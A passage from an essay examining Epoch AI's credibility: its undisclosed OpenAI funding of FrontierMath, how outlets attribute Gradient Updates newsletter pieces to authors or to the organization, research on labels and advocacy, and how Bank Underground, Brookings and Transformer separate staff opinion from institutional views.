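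Besiroglu, who was still Epoch's associate director, apologized and said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, but by Epoch's account the contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Sevilla later wrote for Epoch that it had told only the contributors who asked, and called this a mistake. He also admitted that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in the FrontierMath results of OpenAI's models.

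FrontierMath was the more serious failure for an organization that presents itself as a neutral source of evidence. Readers who distrusted the founders of Mechanize could ignore their newsletter issues and still use Epoch's databases. But to decide how far to trust the o3 score, they needed to know who owned the problems, and Epoch withheld that information. A notice about authors' opinions would not have covered the benchmark, which Epoch presented as its own work.

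Epoch responded by promising to keep ownership of future benchmarks, give AI companies equitable access to them and name the funders before release. Its current policy commits it to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. Epoch also discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, which gives it a financial interest in the industry it studies. The policy has no matching rule for the business interests of individual authors, a gap that Erdil's April issue exposed.

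### Whether funders and clients relied on Epoch less

Leong's prediction about fundraising has not come true. Epoch AI lists an $8.5 million grant from Coefficient Giving in April 2025, the month of the dispute, though the funder may have decided on it before Mechanize launched. Better evidence comes from 2026, when Coefficient Giving gave about $26 million, twice its total for 2022 to 2024. That included $22.7 million for general support in October. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports AI safety work, made two smaller grants in 2026.

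AI companies also kept working with Epoch. xAI commissioned model evaluations in 2025. In 2026, Google DeepMind had Epoch evaluate a mathematics system on FrontierMath, and OpenAI's projects with Epoch included an audit of the FrontierMath data. The European Union's AI Office consulted Epoch the same year. Epoch last lists work for the British technology department in 2024/25 and for Anthropic in 2024, but it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000, and clients stop commissioning work for many reasons.

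The list can't show who considered hiring Epoch and decided against it, or how much more Epoch might have raised without the two controversies. Demand for information about AI also grew enormously over the same period. But if the people who pay for Epoch's work trusted it less after 2025, their spending did not show it. In October 2026 Epoch AI even announced an initiative to audit benchmarks.

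## Do readers keep the author's view apart from the organization's?

Writers who cite Gradient Updates often name the author, but several credit the finding to Epoch, and at least one called one of its issues an Epoch report. The eight citations below are only examples, so they can't show how common each kind of credit is.

### How other writers credit the newsletter

Several outlets covered Josh You's estimate, in Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), that a typical query uses about 0.3 watt-hours, a tenth of the figure people usually cited. He assumed that a 400-word answer takes about 10^14 arithmetic operations, which would occupy an Nvidia H100 chip for roughly a second at a realistic rate of use. Including its share of the power used by the server and data center, the chip would draw about 1,050 watts, or 0.3 watt-hours over that second. Different assumptions gave estimates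 from 0.1 to 4 watt-hours.

Windows Central's *Shockingly, ChatGPT doesn't consume as much power as previously thought* called Josh You's signed issue "a new report by Epoch AI", although it also quoted You. PC Gamer's *New research says ChatGPT likely consumes 10 times less energy* quoted the issue's warning about uncertainty and attributed it to Epoch AI, although You's next sentence in the original begins "I've tried to err on the side of pessimism". Eighteen months later, Global Footprint Network's *Digging Deeper* (2026) also credited Epoch AI with going back through the older calculation. The Birchtree blog post *New estimates have ChatGPT using 10x less power than previously thought* was more exact, introducing the piece as "Josh You publishing a study on Epoch AI".

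You also wrote an issue on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He argued that the computing power used to train them could not keep growing so fast for long. TechRepublic's *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst* (2025) attributed this argument first to research from Epoch and then to You. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* did the same.

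People who discuss an argument at length seem more careful to separate the author's view from the organization's. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum to one of Matthew Barnett's newsletter issues, names the author, the website and the newsletter in its first sentence. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning under uncertainty about AI, attributes the 2045 forecast for the automation of remote work to Erdil himself and separately credits Epoch with a 2023 summary of other people's forecasts.

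But Forethought also calls Erdil a co-founder of Epoch AI, and he is not among the seven founders listed in Epoch's 2022 launch announcement. He did co-found Mechanize, which may explain the mistake. The error makes his forecast look closer to Epoch's view than it was, since readers may expect a founder to speak for the organization.

In these examples, readers credited forecasts and arguments to a person more reliably than they did the energy measurement. That makes sense, because a measurement looks like something an organization has established. But crediting it to the organization can confuse readers when the organization publishes another number. In a later overview, Epoch AI gave about 0.6 watt-hours for answering a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. The two figures measure different things, but a reader who knew the first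 as "Epoch's estimate" could easily think Epoch had doubled it.

The journalists had some excuse for describing the newsletter as research, since Epoch AI itself called Gradient Updates "shorter-form research and commentary" in a mid-2025 digest.

### How Epoch credits it

Epoch AI says on its About page that it has "conducted highly cited research on the economics of AI", and its first example is work on the consequences of automating remote work. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI Research* preserves a copy of the page from 20 March 2026, and in that copy the example links to an issue of Gradient Updates. Epoch was therefore taking credit, as an organization, for a post in a series that it doesn't necessarily endorse.

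The issue is Barnett's, and much of it is research by any ordinary standard. In Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, he had the model GPT-4o classify the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and found that people could do about 34% of them remotely. He then estimated what would happen to the economy if AI took over those tasks, using a standard formula for output:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

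Here R is remote work, N is non-remote work, α sets the weight of remote work and A is technology. The result depends mostly on how easily one kind of work can replace the other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Barnett assumed that AI would multiply the amount of remote work by 100 to 1,000. If σ is 0.5, non-remote work becomes a bottleneck and the US economy only doubles, but if σ is 10, the economy grows more than tenfold.

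Barnett thought the larger figure more likely, partly because US output fell by only about 9% in early 2020, when roughly a third of workers moved to working from home. He acknowledged that the fall might instead have been small because many people could have done their jobs from home all along, and because official statistics missed a decline in quality. He concluded that a tenfold expansion "seems probable". Epoch could reasonably vouch for the classification and the arithmetic without sharing that judgment. But the link on its About page doesn't distinguish between them, so a visitor who follows it has good reason to think Epoch stands behind the whole piece.

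Epoch's list of its ten most popular short pieces of 2025, signed by the "Epoch AI team", combines Data Insights and newsletter issues. The introduction includes the notice about authors' views, and the summaries mostly credit authors by first name. The team wrote that Erdil and Barnett "argued" their case about broad automation, but it effectively endorsed You's energy estimate when it wrote that the piece helped by "showing" that AI's energy use was not very significant at the time.

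In its 2025 impact report, Epoch AI (2026) counted 40 newsletter issues and 14 reports and papers among the year's outputs, and described the newsletter as commentary by individual authors. Yet the people whose testimonials it printed credited the organization. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI reported hearing people in federal policy circles say "I like what Epoch wrote". Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security praised "Epoch's analysis and commentary" on subjects such as reasoning models. These quotations show what Epoch is happy to take credit for, but they are weak evidence of what readers think, because Epoch chose them.

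Authors can also blur the distinction between their own views and the organization's. At the top of the energy issue, You explained that "we" meant the collective judgment of himself and two colleagues who had helped him. Later in the issue, he wrote that "we previously estimated" the size of GPT-4o and mentioned a Chinese model "which we wrote about recently". In those passages, "we" seems to mean the newsletter or Epoch as a whole.

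The labels on Epoch AI's website don't carry over to Substack. The website's *Anson Ho* page labels the August 2026 article on US economic statistics as a report, but Epoch's Substack archive lists it in the same format as the Gradient Updates issues before and after it.

### Whether a byline and a notice are enough

Epoch arguably already does what a publisher reasonably can. Authors sign their posts and mostly write in the first person. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) wrote that he "would guess" there was roughly a 1 in 3 chance of human wages falling below subsistence level within 20 years. A careful reader wouldn't mistake that for an official forecast. The notice now appears on the posts and even in Epoch AI's digest. Epoch can't stop reporters from shortening "an analyst at Epoch" to "Epoch", much as they shorten the names of university research groups.

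The notice doesn't reach the many people who learn of a finding without opening the post, such as someone who reads about You's estimate in a gaming magazine. Regular subscribers may learn how the series works, but Epoch AI had only 10,300 of them at the start of 2026, while 987,000 people used its website during 2025.

Even readers who see the notice may give a post extra weight because Epoch published it. Few of them can check an estimate of the elasticity of substitution, so they rely partly on Epoch's reputation, which it earned largely with its databases. Epoch also employs most of the authors and invites the others. By publishing them on its own site, Epoch endorses them as people worth listening to, even if it disagrees with their conclusions, and the notice can't cancel that endorsement.

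### Experiments on advocacy, labels and disagreement

Research on scientists suggests that individuals can express opinions without much harm to the group they belong to. Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, showed each of 1,235 American adults one of six versions of a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist. The versions ranged from a plain statement of findings to a call for a specific policy. The scientist lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Calling for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants did not measurably reduce his credibility, so which policy he advocated seems to have mattered more than whether he advocated one.

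Trust in climate scientists in general did not differ significantly between the six versions. This is the most encouraging result for Epoch, but a profession is a much looser group than an organization with 21 full-time staff, so readers may find it easier to separate one climate scientist from the rest than Erdil from Epoch.

Institutions seem to run a greater risk when they state opinions as their own. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested the effect of the journal *Nature* endorsing Joe Biden in the 2020 US election. Some of the 4,260 participants read about the endorsement and others about the journal's new design. Donald Trump's supporters who read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less than those who read about the design, and fewer of them asked for its articles on COVID-19 vaccines. They also trusted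 scientists in general less. The effects on Biden's supporters were small and mostly not statistically significant.

Backing a presidential candidate is far more partisan than forecasting AI progress, so Epoch would probably do itself less damage by taking a position on AI timelines. Still, the experiment supports Epoch's decision not to speak as an organization on divisive questions, because the damage to *Nature* extended to its scientific articles. Letting staff give their own opinions instead helps only if readers notice who is speaking.

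Many readers may not keep the two apart. For *Story Labels Alone Don't Increase Trust* (2017), the Center for Media Engagement at the University of Texas at Austin had American adults read a news story with or without a label such as "opinion" or "analysis". Nearly half didn't notice whether the story had a label, and those who did were often wrong about which one it was. Participants remembered a short explanation inside the story better than a label above it. This suggests that Epoch's full-sentence notice should work better than the "Newsletter" tag on its website, which describes how a piece is distributed rather than whether it contains opinion.

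Visible disagreement may also hurt an organization's reputation. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, compared experiments on several kinds of uncertainty. Messages about disagreement among experts tended to have negative effects, such as lower credibility for the science, while numerical error ranges generally had neutral or positive effects. So Ho's 80% range for software progress may be safer for Epoch's reputation than Erdil and Barnett's threefold gap over AI timelines, even though both are honest accounts of uncertainty.

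None of these studies tested Epoch's readers. They mostly concern the general public, and several of their topics, such as climate change and vaccines, were already political. People who choose to read a long post about AI timelines probably expect experts to disagree, and may trust an organization more for showing that disagreement. Policymakers who get the same post as a one-line summary are likely to respond more like the participants in the experiments.

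### How other institutions handle the problem

Other organizations that publish their staff's opinions divide responsibility in different ways. Bank Underground is a staff blog that the Bank of England started in 2015. Brookings is an American policy research institution whose scholars regularly make recommendations to governments. Transformer, a publication that covers AI for decision-makers, sets out its rules in *Editorial standards and ethics*.

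| | Who reviews staff opinion | What the notice tells readers | Positions taken by the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bank Underground** | Its public description names no reviewer | Authors write as individuals, and posts don't represent the Bank's official views | Yes, the Bank has official policies |
| **Brookings** | It has a quality review policy, but scholars have the final say | All its work represents the authors' sole conclusions | None |
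| **Transformer** | Its editors and fact-checkers, as for all its articles | Its work represents its reporters and contributors, not its publisher | A few stated core views about AI |
| **Gradient Updates** | Colleagues comment on at least some drafts | Posts represent their authors and not necessarily Epoch | None on AI policy, though Epoch implicitly endorses its reports |

The Bank of England has reduced the branding problem by giving its staff blog, Bank Underground, a different name and a separate website. The blog also warns readers that posts may contradict the Bank's official position or one another. Readers can more easily separate staff views from official ones at a central bank, because they can compare a post about inflation with the Bank's published policy. Epoch usually has no official forecast to compare with Erdil's. Readers who want to know when Epoch expects AI to automate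 remote work will find only forecasts by its current and former staff, and may use those instead.

Brookings applies the same rule to everything from books to blog posts, so readers don't have to work out which publications it endorses, but the drawback is that it endorses none of them. Epoch could hardly disclaim all its work, because it wants people with opposing views of AI to rely on its data. Like Epoch on its About page, Brookings also wants recognition for work whose conclusions belong to the authors, and it asks anyone who uses its material to credit the Brookings Institution as the source.

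Transformer is more open about its starting point. It tells readers it sees a non-negligible chance that society is close to developing AI that would radically reshape the world, and that such AI could pose society-wide risks. It also encourages staff and contributors, who don't all agree, to share their own views. A newcomer to Gradient Updates would have had to infer from the posts any assumptions that Epoch's staff shared.

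Transformer also bars its staff from owning shares in companies they cover or in funds that specialize in AI. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company can't cover that company, and must disclose the conflict when writing about its competitors. Brookings has conflict-of-interest rules for its own scholars and a disclosure policy for outside contributors. A similar rule at Epoch could have covered Erdil's undisclosed role in Mechanize.
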